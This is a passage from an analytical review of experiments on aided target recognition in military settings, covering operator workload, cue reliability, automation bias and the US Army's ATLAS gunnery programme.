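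| Long-range drone that identifies equipment | A place or one object | Planning before a long flight, video if the link holds | Finding the place, sometimes picking the object, and steering |

The planners of a Brimstone salvo may have hours to work, and staff who know where friendly units are and who controls the road, but possibly no one looks at the particular vehicle that a missile hits. A drone pilot looks at the vehicle, but perhaps for only two seconds, on a flickering screen, before jamming cuts the picture. Planners are more likely to miss a civilian truck that enters the area after they have chosen it, whereas a pilot is more likely to misjudge which side a truck belongs to.

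Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a robotics researcher, told a committee of the UK Parliament that autonomy in weapons is a matter of degree, and that an effectively autonomous torpedo existed in 1897. He is right that weapons have long been able to steer without a human. A drone that follows a tank its operator has marked, despite jamming, may need more advanced software than a missile that attacks any large metal object in a defined area, but it leaves less of the choice of target to the machine.

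## Experiments on cueing, speed and workload

Reago and Gercken claimed in 1996 that aided search cut the time needed to acquire a target by about a factor of ten, and Ratches later cited the same saving. The figure could refer to the time a sensor takes to sweep the scene, the time before an operator first looks at a target, or the time an operator needs to judge every mark and pass on the results. These times can differ greatly, as De Maio and Becker found in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (1994), a US Army and NASA experiment in a helicopter simulator.

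Twelve Apache aviators scouted a sector 45 degrees wide and sent a list of the vehicles in it. The sector held up to 14 military vehicles, along with wrecks, rocks, dead trees and cows. With the manual system, the aviator steered a thermal camera around the sector while the helicopter hovered in view. The aided systems had the controls planned for the Comanche helicopter, so the aviator could start an automatic sweep and study the stored images from behind cover. One aided system used only the camera, and the other combined it with the Longbow radar. The researchers simulated the recognition software by setting its detection and false alarm rates, so they tested how people use such software, not how well any real program works.

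The helicopter was in view for an average of 258 seconds with the manual system and 37 to 61 seconds with the aided ones, a reduction by a factor of four to seven. The time needed to finish the list fell much less, by a little over 50 seconds (about 20%) with the combined system and not at all with the camera-only system. Accuracy hardly changed, because the vehicles stood out clearly in the thermal image and aviators missed only 42 of 3,095 across all the systems.

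Even the shorter exposure probably had little to do with target recognition, because it depended mainly on how long the automatic sweep took. A helicopter that recorded the same sweep and played it back without marks would have been in view for about as long. The manual crews had no such recording, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of studying stored images while behind cover.

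### Pilots, recognisers and radar images

In 1993 the US Air Force flight-tested a target recogniser in an F-16's LANTIRN pod, which contains a thermal camera for finding targets at night. At high magnification the camera's field of view was only 1.67 degrees wide, and aircrews compared using it to "looking through a soda straw". *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task* (Turner, 1995) describes the trial. On each of 29 flights, the pilot made two comparison passes with the recogniser and two without, simulating as many missile launches as he could. Researchers recorded correct and incorrect designations, distances and workload.

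The Pentagon classified the results, and Turner wrote that there were too few well-controlled passes to show more than trends. Even with more passes, the design would have limited the conclusions, because on the aided passes the pilot was told to follow the recogniser's recommendations explicitly, although he could also reject a target. Those passes could measure how quickly a pilot approves targets but could show little about how well he judges them.

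The Air Force then tested three other recognisers in the laboratory on thermal video from the flights, and Turner tested 12 people on the same video. Comparing the people with the recognisers was difficult. If a test uses separate pictures, some with a target and some without, researchers can calculate the share of empty pictures that produce a false alarm. A moving video of a landscape has no such set of empty pictures, so the engineers testing the recognisers used a form of the ROC curve based on the number of false alarms. Turner worked out how to draw the same curve for people, and the results agreed closely with a standard measure of how well people distinguish targets from background.

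The people did worse as the distance increased, especially in humid air. The flights had suggested that the recogniser did best at long range, where people struggled, which would be a good reason to combine them. But Turner left the direct comparison to later work, so his experiment provides only the human results.

Two years later, See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, had 12 observers look for a Scud missile launcher in 180 radar images, both with and without cues. None of the observers had used radar operationally. Every image contained the launcher, a truck that resembled it and a communications van. The cues were four boxes per image, and observers could switch them off or choose an object outside them.

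Overall, observers located the launcher in 79% of images with or without the boxes, and correct answers took about five and a half seconds either way. The boxes raised observers' average confidence rating from 4.1 to 4.4 out of 6. However, results varied considerably depending on what the boxes marked.

| What the boxes marked | Launcher located | Time for correct answers | Confidence (out of 6) |
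|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 79% | 5.5 seconds | 4.1 |
| Background only | 71% | 8.3 seconds | 3.9 |
| Launcher and truck, plus two places in the background | 80% | 5.0 seconds | 4.7 |
| All three vehicles, plus one place in the background | 88% | 4.2 seconds | 4.7 |

When all four boxes were false, the observers did worse than with no aid. Accuracy fell most beside a line of trees, from 80% to 61%. Among scattered pines and bushes, it fell from 63% to 51%, and correct answers took 14.5 seconds instead of 8.6. On open ground, they found the launcher every time despite the four false boxes. They could apparently ignore bad cues when the target was obvious, but not when it was harder to find and a good cue would have been more useful.

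The finding is weaker than it looks because See and colleagues compared the images with four false boxes to the average for all the unaided images, rather than to the same images without boxes. The software may have missed the vehicles in images that were harder for people too, which would explain part of the drop. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison before they saw the data. A simple explanation for the good result in the last row is that the observers knew three bright spots close together were the best sign of the launcher, and boxes on all three vehicles showed them that cluster.

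Most of the earlier experiments that See and colleagues reviewed found that cues improved accuracy, provided there were few false alarms. In a 1986 radar simulation by Jauer and colleagues, operators found 67% of targets both without cues and with an aid that produced three false alarms per image. They found 90% with one false alarm per image and 93% with none.

The effects on speed were less consistent, and none came close to a tenfold saving. Fulkerson found in 1980 that good cues made people faster. In a 1991 ship identification experiment by Kibbe and Weisgerber, the best aid saved only about 0.3 seconds over working unaided, which was not a significant difference. In 1997 Entin and Entin found that their aid improved accuracy but made decisions about 25% slower, possibly because people took time to call up the software's supporting information.

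### A gunner who also operates a robot

In most of these experiments, people had little to do except look for targets. A gunner in a vehicle also has to talk to the crew, and in the mid-2000s the US Army considered having him control an unmanned ground vehicle as well. This robot would work with a planned combat vehicle whose crew of three had nobody free to control it. A workload model suggested that the gunner had the most spare capacity, but it also predicted that he would sometimes stop looking for targets to attend to the robot.

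The Army Research Laboratory tested the idea in three simulator experiments. In the first, by Chen and Joyner in 2006, people without cues found fewer targets around their own vehicle when they also had to handle a robot, and they did worst when driving it by remote control. In 2007, Chen and Terrence added perfectly reliable cues. The cues improved performance on the gunnery, robotics and communication tasks and lowered workload ratings, but participants noticed fewer civilians, whom the software did not mark.

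No real recogniser is perfect, so Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, gave the third group of participants cues that were often wrong. The participants were 24 university students. Each sat at a gunnery screen and a robot control screen during three simulated drives of about 15 minutes each. On the gunnery screen, the student turned a sight through 360 degrees to find and engage ten hostile targets and report ten civilians.

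At the same time, the student had to find targets through the robot's sensors. The robot task changed from drive to drive. In the easiest, the student only watched video from the robot as the robot drove itself. In another, the student also examined still images from the robot's scans. In the third, the student drove the robot with a joystick. A synthetic voice also asked a question every 33 seconds, such as which direction the enemy was from the robot.

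The cues helped only with the gunnery task. Eight small vibrating devices around the student's waist indicated the direction of a supposed hostile target to the nearest 45 degrees, and a red dot on a diagram of the vehicle gave the same information. The student still had to turn the sight and find the target. The aid was prone to false alarms for half the students and to misses for the other half.

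| In each drive | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets cued | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| False cues | 8 | 0 |
| Occasions when it correctly gave no cue | 2 | 10 |
| Correct responses overall | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of cues that were real | 56% | 100% |

The two aids were therefore equally reliable by the usual measure but called for opposite behaviour. With the first, the best policy was to check every cue, because every hostile target would be cued. With the second, the student could trust every cue but had to keep searching, because most targets were not cued.

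The next table gives the average results. In each cell, the first figure is for the aid prone to false alarms and the second is for the aid prone to misses.

| Task | Watching the robot's video | Examining its still images | Driving the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets found by the gunner | 78% / 61% | 55% / 53% | 64% / 50% |
| Civilians found by the gunner | 33% / 58% | 44% / 47% | 32% / 41% |
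| Targets found with the robot | 91% / 91% | 64% / 74% | 77% / 64% |
| Spoken questions answered correctly | 80% / 87% | 77% / 81% | 78% / 81% |

The students missed about a third of the hostile targets even when the aid had cued all of them, so they must have ignored or failed to follow up many of the cues. With the other aid, they found more than half the targets although it had cued only a fifth, so they found most of those targets by searching on their own.

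The gunnery aid also affected the robot task, which it wasn't designed to help with. Students found more targets when driving the robot if the aid was prone to false alarms, but did better when examining still images if it was prone to misses. Chen and Terrence suggest that an aid that misses targets takes attention away from other work only when that work is hard enough. This fits the driving result but doesn't explain why students did better on the still images with the aid that was prone to misses. They found no significant effect of the type of aid on the spoken questions.

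Earlier research on people monitoring simulated drones had suggested that false alarms reduce *compliance*, meaning people's willingness to act on a cue, and mostly harm the task that the aid supports. It had also suggested that misses reduce *reliance*, meaning people's willingness to leave a task alone until a cue comes, and mostly harm their other tasks. In 2007, however, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance.

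Chen and Terrence thought that differences between people might explain the conflict. Before the test, their students had completed a questionnaire on how well they could concentrate and switch between tasks. Students who rated their control of attention as low found more hostile targets with the aid prone to false alarms, while those who rated it as high did better with the aid prone to misses. The same reversal appeared in the robot task.

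This is probably because students with low ratings relied on the aid. They followed its cues, which worked well when every target had one, but when the aid missed most targets they waited for cues that never came. Students with high ratings relied more on themselves. They searched well when cues were rare, but ignored too many cues when half were false. The two groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the aid, so asking operators how much they trust it would not show an army which of them depend on it most.

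Only 12 students used each aid in this experiment, and dividing them by attention made the groups smaller still. The researchers also report a significant reversal for finding civilians, but their statistic (F = 3.6, with 1 and 16 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The results for hostile targets and the robot task meet that threshold.

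The experiment does give one practical reason to cue by vibration, which is that someone watching two screens has little visual attention to spare for a third source of information. Even so, 36% of the students relied mostly or entirely on the red dot, compared with 41% who relied on the vibrations. Students who scored lower on tests of spatial ability tended to prefer the dot. The researchers suggested drawing the cue on the gunner's view for such people, so that they wouldn't have to look away from the scene.

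### The 70 percent threshold

In a 2005 synthesis of experiments on automated aids, Wickens and Dixon put the "cross-over point" at a reliability of 0.70, below which an unreliable aid was worse than none. This widely cited rule implies that both of Chen and Terrence's aids, at 60%, should have done harm. Their experiment can't confirm this, because none of the students worked without an aid.

An aid can do harm even though the operator can always ignore it. Following a false cue takes time, and so does deciding whether to follow it. A person who has come to expect cues may also search less carefully without them. An aid is worse than none when this harm outweighs the benefit of the targets it helps to find.

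That point cannot be at 70% for every task, because reliability combines misses and false alarms and depends on how often targets appear. In the gunnery experiment, a real hostile target was present on half the occasions for a cue. If targets had appeared on only one occasion in 20, the aid prone to false alarms would still have cued every target and 80% of the non-targets, but its reliability would have fallen from 60% to 24%. The aid prone to misses would still have cued only a fifth of the targets, but its reliability would have risen to 96%, compared with 95% for a device that never gave a cue.

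Under the 70% rule, the aid that finds almost nothing would count as excellent and the one that finds everything would count as harmful. An army that searches mostly empty ground should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately.

The rule also doesn't account for how hard the choice is. An aid that is right half the time adds nothing when the question is yes-or-no with equally likely answers, but it provides a lot of information when there are seven possible answers. In several experiments that See and colleagues reviewed, people had to name one of seven classes of ship, so an aid that guessed at random would be right only 14% of the time. Weisgerber and Savage found in 1990 that an aid that was right half the time made people more accurate, and Adams found a similar result in 1991 with an aid that was 60% accurate.

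The radar experiments suggest different limits again. After their review, See and colleagues concluded that an aid must find at least 70% of targets with no more than four false alarms per image, while Jauer and colleagues recommended at most one. Their own aid found the launcher in 67% of images and did no overall harm. The 70% figure is a reasonable warning that mediocre aids can backfire, but an aid still needs to be tested with its intended users, on terrain like that where they will use it.

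### From searching to checking

Even a good aid replaces one kind of work with another. In De Maio and Becker's simulator, aviators using the manual system alternated between a wide view to find groups of vehicles and a narrow view to identify them. With the aided systems, they first accepted or rejected the software's marks, then searched a small area around the main group for anything the software had missed.

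The number of marks determined whether this saved time. On average, the researchers' settings would have produced about eight marks per scan with the combined system and about 17 with the camera alone. The extra nine were all false alarms, and the camera-only lists took a little over 50 seconds longer, or roughly six seconds per extra mark. Some of the extra time may have gone on labelling, because the camera-only system proposed only broad classes such as "tracked", while the combined system proposed "tank" or "truck".

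An aid saves time only if the searching it removes takes longer than the checking it adds. If each mark takes six seconds to check, an aid that removes two minutes of searching saves a minute when it produces 10 marks, but saves nothing when it produces 20 or more. The radar experiment suggests that each check takes longer in cluttered terrain, which would lower the 20-mark limit there.

Lowering the software's detection threshold in the helicopter simulator lengthened the whole task, because aviators had many more rocks to reject. The average time to check each mark fell, because they could reject a rock faster than they could accept and label a tank. A test that reported only the time per mark would have wrongly suggested that the lower threshold was better.

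The display added to the aviators' work. It showed the first 18 marks as small pictures in groups of six, which they could go through quickly, but to see any others they had to step through the 92 frames of the camera's sweep. They spent more than twice as long in the frames as on the small pictures but dealt with fewer targets there, partly because they also searched the frames for vehicles the software had missed.

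De Maio and Becker recommended showing every mark as a small picture and counting any mark the aviator did not accept as rejected. Rejecting by default would save a touch of the screen for each false alarm. It would also drop from the list any target the aviator never got round to judging, which is safer for bystanders than accepting by default but could leave an enemy vehicle unreported.

Aviators rated workload on a scale where 7 was best. The manual system averaged 4.8, the camera-only system 5.1 and the combined system 5.7. The researchers concluded that the combined system reduced workload compared with the manual one, but drew no such conclusion about the camera-only system. The time needed to finish the list had followed the same pattern, whereas both aided systems had cut the time in view of the enemy equally. The flight path was prerecorded, so the aviators did no flying and the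 ratings cover only the work of finding targets.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these measurements with military operators and current recognition software. Newer software may produce fewer false alarms, which would help a great deal. The time a person needs to judge an indistinct vehicle has probably changed less, because it also depends on the image and the person.

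Any effort that cues save may go into additional work. Dougherty expected analysts to use it to examine more images, and the Army wanted its gunner to use it to operate a robot. In the 2008 gunnery experiment, the average workload score was 61 when students only watched the robot's video, 70 when they examined its images and 78 when they drove it. According to *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009), the Air Force was exploring whether one operator could watch video from several drones at once, partly to reduce the number of people needed to operate them. Carretta and colleagues expected the additional videos to increase both searching and mental workload. Under such a plan, cues would let a force do the same job with fewer people, but each person might be as busy as before.

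## Experiments on automation bias in target recognition

An operator who works through the software's marks quickly may still judge some of them wrongly. Psychologists call it an error of commission when automation bias leads the operator to accept a false mark, and an error of omission when it leads the operator to overlook a target the software didn't mark.

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, deliberately set up errors of commission. In one trial, a student wears an augmented-reality headset, which draws images over the room, and studies a picture of an object built from five coloured toy blocks. After five seconds the picture disappears, and a green arrow guides the student to one of 48 such objects around the room. That object resembles the pictured one but differs in two respects, such as a colour and a shape. The right object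 isn't in the room, and the student should select a plain blue block to report this. Students in these trials usually selected the object under the arrow.

In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) studied errors of omission. In one of their trials, a service member pilots a simulated drone over terrain with camouflaged targets. A cue marks a target the pilot expects, while an unexpected target appears alongside it without a cue. If the cue draws the pilot's attention so strongly that they miss the unexpected target, psychologists call this attentional tunnelling.

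### Following a wrong arrow

Warden and colleagues tested 56 psychology students. Half received cues that were always right, and the other half received cues that were wrong in 17% of trials. The researchers warned the second half that the cues might not be perfectly reliable. Besides the arrow, they tried a small map that showed the target's position and a picture of the target that stayed in view throughout the search. Students were slower overall with the map than with the arrow, but the two gave almost identical results when the cue was wrong.

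| | Arrow | Picture of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
| Correct answers when the cue was wrong | 13% | 43% |
| Time taken to reject a wrong cue | 41 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time taken when the answer was wrong | 11 seconds | 38 seconds |

The paper also gives 57% for correct answers with a wrong picture cue, but its estimate of the error rate fits 43%.

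Without an aid, students were right about 65% of the time. With an arrow that was wrong in two of 12 trials, their overall accuracy works out to about 76%. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore have recommended the arrow, even though students caught hardly any of its mistakes.

A simple model of search helps to explain why. Someone who inspects *n* objects one by one, spending a time *T* on each, finds the target on average after looking at half of them. The search takes

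a + nT/2

where *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A correct cue reduces this to a + T. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *a* was 4.6 seconds and *T* was 0.29 seconds, so confirming and responding took up nearly all the time that was left. Once a cue has removed the search, a person in a hurry can save more time only by confirming less carefully.

The warning didn't make students noticeably more careful. Those with imperfect cues answered about as fast as those with perfect ones. They also received no feedback, so they had no way to learn that they were accepting wrong cues.

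Some of the errors may have been failures of memory. Students using the arrow had to compare the marked object with a picture they had seen for five seconds, and their unaided results show that this was hard. A student could have checked carefully and still forgotten the colour of one block. The picture cue removed that difficulty, which probably explains much of its advantage when the cue was wrong. This suggests that gun sights should also show a reference image of the claimed vehicle beside the mark. However, students with the picture cue took longer in this experiment than students with no aid.

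Students searching for toy blocks have a very different task from soldiers searching for an enemy, but Warden and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which soldiers used cues that were right 85% of the time. An arrow shown in a headset helped the soldiers more than a handheld display did when the cue was right, but hurt their performance more when the cue pointed at a non-target.

### Missing what has no mark

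Yeh and Wickens tested 16 military personnel. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) reports that the participants also had a terrain association task, which normally means matching the ground in view to a map. Some targets had cues, which were right either every time or 75% of the time. The terrain appeared at two levels of realism.

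Cues helped the participants find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable. Yeh (2000) likewise found, in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, that people noticed an unexpected target beside a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable, presumably because they could not count on the cue and kept looking around.

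More realistic imagery made participants rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable, although an army might expect a sharper picture to help operators check the software. Yeh also found that realism did not directly change how much people trusted the display. As in the gunnery experiment with students, stated trust poorly predicted how much people relied on the aid.

Later evidence for tunnelling is weaker. In three experiments in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), people searched for a routine target and for a less expected, high-priority target that was never cued. They clearly tended to follow wrong cues, but showed only a trend towards missing the high-priority target.

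*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony et al., 2022), a study from the US Army's Soldier Center, examined whether the look of a cue matters. Medical researchers had found that conspicuous marks on scans could make doctors miss unmarked abnormalities or stop searching too early, especially when abnormalities were rare. The study therefore compared an ordinary yellow box with a soft yellow glow, which had worked better than hard outlines in still images.

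The analysis covered 40 male soldiers, who guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. In each trial, a figure in uniform walked towards the soldier, who had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether to shoot or let the figure pass. Some patterns were clear, and others were an almost even mixture of friendly and enemy camouflage. The soldier also had to report a civilian who might appear in one of four windows and whom the software never marked. About ten other civilians were usually in view, and the software wrongly marked a third of them.

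The marks, a box or a glow, made almost no difference to how quickly soldiers looked at the approaching figure or how many mistakes they made in telling friend from enemy. Soldiers reported the civilian in the window 87.5% of the time, with no notable difference between the box, the glow and no mark. With the box, however, they let the figure come about two and a half metres closer before deciding.

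This is consistent with Yeh and Wickens, because soldiers could expect the civilian. He appeared in about 80% of trials, always in one of the same four windows, and kept moving slightly. Soldiers often reported him without looking directly at him. They may also have learned from the many false marks on other civilians to pay little attention to the software.

The soft glow did worse than the box in some respects. Soldiers reported 90% of the window civilians who appeared at a set time, but only 81% of those who appeared while the soldiers were looking at the approaching figure. They rated their frustration at 45, compared with 36 without marks. Several complained of eye discomfort, and the researchers suspected that the glow flickered as the figure moved. The experiment is therefore a poor test of subtle cues in general, but it shows that a design that works on still images can fail on a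 moving target.

### A detector that favours one side

Software can also influence an identification without labeling figures as friendly or hostile. If a detector finds 90% of hostile figures but only 30% of friendly ones, and a street holds equal numbers of both, three quarters of the marked figures will be hostile. A mark is then evidence that a figure is hostile, even though the software draws the same box around every figure it detects.

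*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers used detectors that marked figures in a virtual environment. Some detectors favoured hostile figures, some favoured friendly ones and some were neutral. The marks helped soldiers detect figures, especially at night, and soldiers were better at telling friend from enemy when a figure was marked. Their threshold for calling a marked figure hostile also shifted with the detector's bias, but less than it should have.

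Psychologists call this "sluggish beta". In signal detection theory, beta measures how strong the evidence must be before a person gives a particular answer, here "hostile". If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best value is the probability that the figure is friendly divided by the probability that it is hostile. When three quarters of marked figures are hostile, the best value is one third, so a soldier should call a figure hostile unless what he sees would be more than three times as likely if the figure were friendly as it would be if the figure were hostile. People with a sluggish beta move their threshold in the right direction, but not far enough.

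The table shows what this would mean for a hypothetical soldier who identifies 77% of figures correctly when both sides are equally common. It gives the number of mistakes he would make among 100 marked figures.

| How far he shifts his threshold | Marks 75% hostile: enemies called friendly | Marks 75% hostile: friends called hostile | Marks 75% friendly: enemies called friendly | Marks 75% friendly: friends called hostile |
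|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 17 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Half as far as he should | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| As far as he should | 5 | 12 | 12 | 5 |

Shifting all the way minimises total mistakes. But with a detector that favours enemies, it also doubles the number of friends he calls hostile, from six to 12. An army that considers shooting a friend much worse than letting an enemy pass would want him to shift less. With a detector that favours friends, the danger is that he shifts too little, because he then calls ten friends hostile when he could have called only five.

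Reiner and colleagues suggest that telling operators about a known bias may help, but to use this information properly, operators also need to know the proportion of friendly to hostile figures in the area. If friendly figures outnumber hostile ones by nine to one, a detector that finds 90% of enemies and 30% of friends will place 75% of its marks on friendly figures. A soldier who had heard only that the detector favours enemies would shift his threshold the wrong way.

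### Showing how sure the software is

Another possible remedy is to show the software's uncertainty beside the mark. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested this in a revised version of the checkpoint task and analysed the results of 29 soldiers. In one condition, the approaching figure had only a box. In the others, the soldier also saw an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, shown as either a bar that filled up or a row of ten dots. The estimate kept changing and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

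There was little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, but the displays did seem to change which mistakes soldiers made with distant figures. When a figure with a clear camouflage pattern started 75 metres away and was marked only with a box, soldiers were cautious about calling it an enemy, and an estimated 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong. With the dots, the estimate was 33%. The ranges around these estimates overlap (6% to 34% and 20% to 47%), so the size of the change is very uncertain. When figures started closer, soldiers were cautious with either display.

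Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the software more when they could not see the target well. But the simulated estimate was least accurate when the figure was far away, which is apparently when the soldiers relied on it most. They gave up some of their usual caution even though the display showed them how uncertain the estimate was.

### Cadets and the public

Survey experiments can test many more people than simulator experiments, but with a much simpler task. *Bending the automation bias curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants checked an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds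 per round.

After answering, participants usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be the most overconfident.

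In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
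|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which they switched to follow wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice results, knowledge of AI and trust in AI. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often in response to a thoroughly tested adviser as to one still in testing. Whether the adviser was human made little difference.

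The last row is meant to measure algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good. Kahn and colleagues conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. As an example of how this error can also kill people, they cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejecting the ship's correct identification of it as civilian.

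The 45% figure is probably much too high, however, because the paper's counts seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The paper describes a filter for rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the paper counts 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 524, and the paper counts 516. If agreements were included, someone who was right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice. The similar rates for the two groups would then be weak evidence of which group is more averse to algorithms.

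The figures for following wrong advice are more trustworthy, because a participant had to change a correct answer to be counted. But if the denominators include agreements, the real rates are higher than those in the table.

It's less clear that training made the difference. Nobody was randomly assigned to a military education. The cadets took the survey three years after the public, in one country instead of nine, and volunteered through a course that offered them a little extra credit. They were also much better at the task. The public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. The statistical model allowed for practice results, but knowledge about AI had no significant effect in it, although one would expect an effect if the academy's AI courses were responsible. Kahn and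 colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

They also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users check the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. In target recognition, that might mean asking the gunner to name the vehicle before showing the software's label. Participants in the survey also answered before they saw any advice, so the survey may understate how often people follow wrong advice that they see first.

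### When the aid is nearly always right

The advice in the surveys was designed to be right only about half the time, so a participant who knew this would have done best to ignore it. An army would field only a much more accurate aid, and people may be worse at catching the mistakes of such an aid.

Suppose an operator reviews 100 marks made by target recognition software, 20 of them wrong. Wrong marks turn up often, so he has a reason to keep checking, and he catches 15. The army then installs better software that gets only five in 100 wrong. Almost every check now confirms the software's mark, so he looks less closely and catches only one error. He now accepts four wrong marks instead of five, a drop of only a fifth, although the software makes a quarter as many errors.

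If the software is wrong with probability *e* and the operator catches a share *c* of its errors, the share of marks that are wrong but accepted is e(1 − c). An engineer who measured *c* with the old software and assumed it would stay at 75% would expect about one accepted error per 100 marks, but the real number would be four. The more accurate software is still an improvement in this example. It would be worse only if the operator had caught nearly all the errors before, or if the few remaining errors were much more harmful.

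These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for the mechanism. Yeh and Wickens's participants were more prone to tunnelling when the cues were always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. The two aids differed in both average accuracy and consistency, so the comparison can't show that accuracy alone is responsible. People using the variable aid may stay alert because they have recently seen it perform badly.

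Yeh and Wickens found that lower reliability also reduced the benefit of the cues, so making an aid less accurate on purpose would be a poor remedy. Telling Warden's students that an aid can fail did little to help. Letting people experience the failures in training, with feedback, might work better, but none of these experiments tested that.

### From the laboratory to combat

The percentages depend too much on the set-up to predict what soldiers would do in combat. In the first checkpoint experiment, soldiers took an average of 15.7 seconds to decide whether to shoot. The follow-up added points, a shorter maximum distance and a small chance that the enemy would shoot first, and the average fell to 3.3 seconds. Real danger could change behaviour at least as much as these few features borrowed from games did.

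It's hard to say whether automation bias would be stronger or weaker in the field than in these experiments. Rejecting a wrong arrow took Warden's students about half a minute longer than accepting it, and a gunner under fire may not have that time. On the other hand, a soldier who fears killing a friend may check more carefully than a student whose mistakes harm nobody. Errors of omission are probably more common in the field. Targets appeared in almost every trial of the checkpoint experiments, whereas a sentry may see none for weeks, and the medical research suggests that people give up searching sooner when targets are rare.

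Fatigue may also affect how much operators trust an aid. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) gave 22 Army drone operators a simulated target aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate. They wanted to create two groups with clearly different levels of trust, but the difference in accuracy wasn't enough by itself. However, the most tired operators trusted the accurate aid more, and distrusted the inaccurate one more, than the others did. With so few people divided by both accuracy and fatigue, this is only a hint that tired operators might rely more on an accurate aid.

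Most of these experiments tested one person working alone. In a military unit, a superior may set a quota or a time limit. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could also instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such orders may accept as many wrong targets as one with automation bias, and better operator training would not fix these errors.

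The finding most likely to carry over to military use is that people follow wrong cues, because it appeared among both students and soldiers and in quite different tasks. The experiments don't establish how often this would happen with a particular sight or drone. To find out, an army would have to plant wrong cues among the right ones in realistic exercises and count how many its own operators accept.

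## The US Army's ATLAS gunnery system and its successors

In February 2019 the US Army asked companies and universities to help it build the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), a target recognition aid for tanks and other armoured vehicles. In the notice, which Inside Defense quoted, the Army said it wanted vehicles to "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews could by hand. Quartz, a business news site, covered the notice on 26 February under a headline about "AI-powered killing machines".

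This was a natural reading. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, said that acquiring, identifying and engaging targets was essentially the UN's definition of lethal autonomy. But Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) explains that the US military uses such words loosely. It counts a better infrared sensor for a tank as a "lethality" upgrade, and it can use "engage" to describe an officer talking with a tribal elder over tea. The people who wrote the notice would have thought the description fitted software that helped a gunner find and aim at a tank.

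Within hours of the notice going online, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, contacted the Army to head off a "firestorm" of bad publicity. The Office of the Secretary of Defense then suggested changes to the wording, according to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019).

The Army added a paragraph, reprinted in Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?*, stating that ATLAS remained subject to Directive 3000.09, that the notice did not change Pentagon policy, and that the department would check every use of AI in the program against its legal and ethical standards. In the paragraph, the Army did not promise that a soldier would confirm each target. The directive doesn't require that either, so citing it did little to settle whether one would. Army engineers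 gave firmer assurances in interviews.

The Army had changed only the notice, despite Defense One's headline. By October 2020 it had also replaced "Automated" in the name with "Aided", which was closer to "assisted", the term its night vision engineers had long preferred. Neither change seems to have affected who decides to fire. In March 2019 the engineers described a system that would list objects, turn the gun towards the one the crew chose and leave the firing to the gunner. The prototype the Army showed reporters in October 2020 worked the same way.

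### One engagement, step by step

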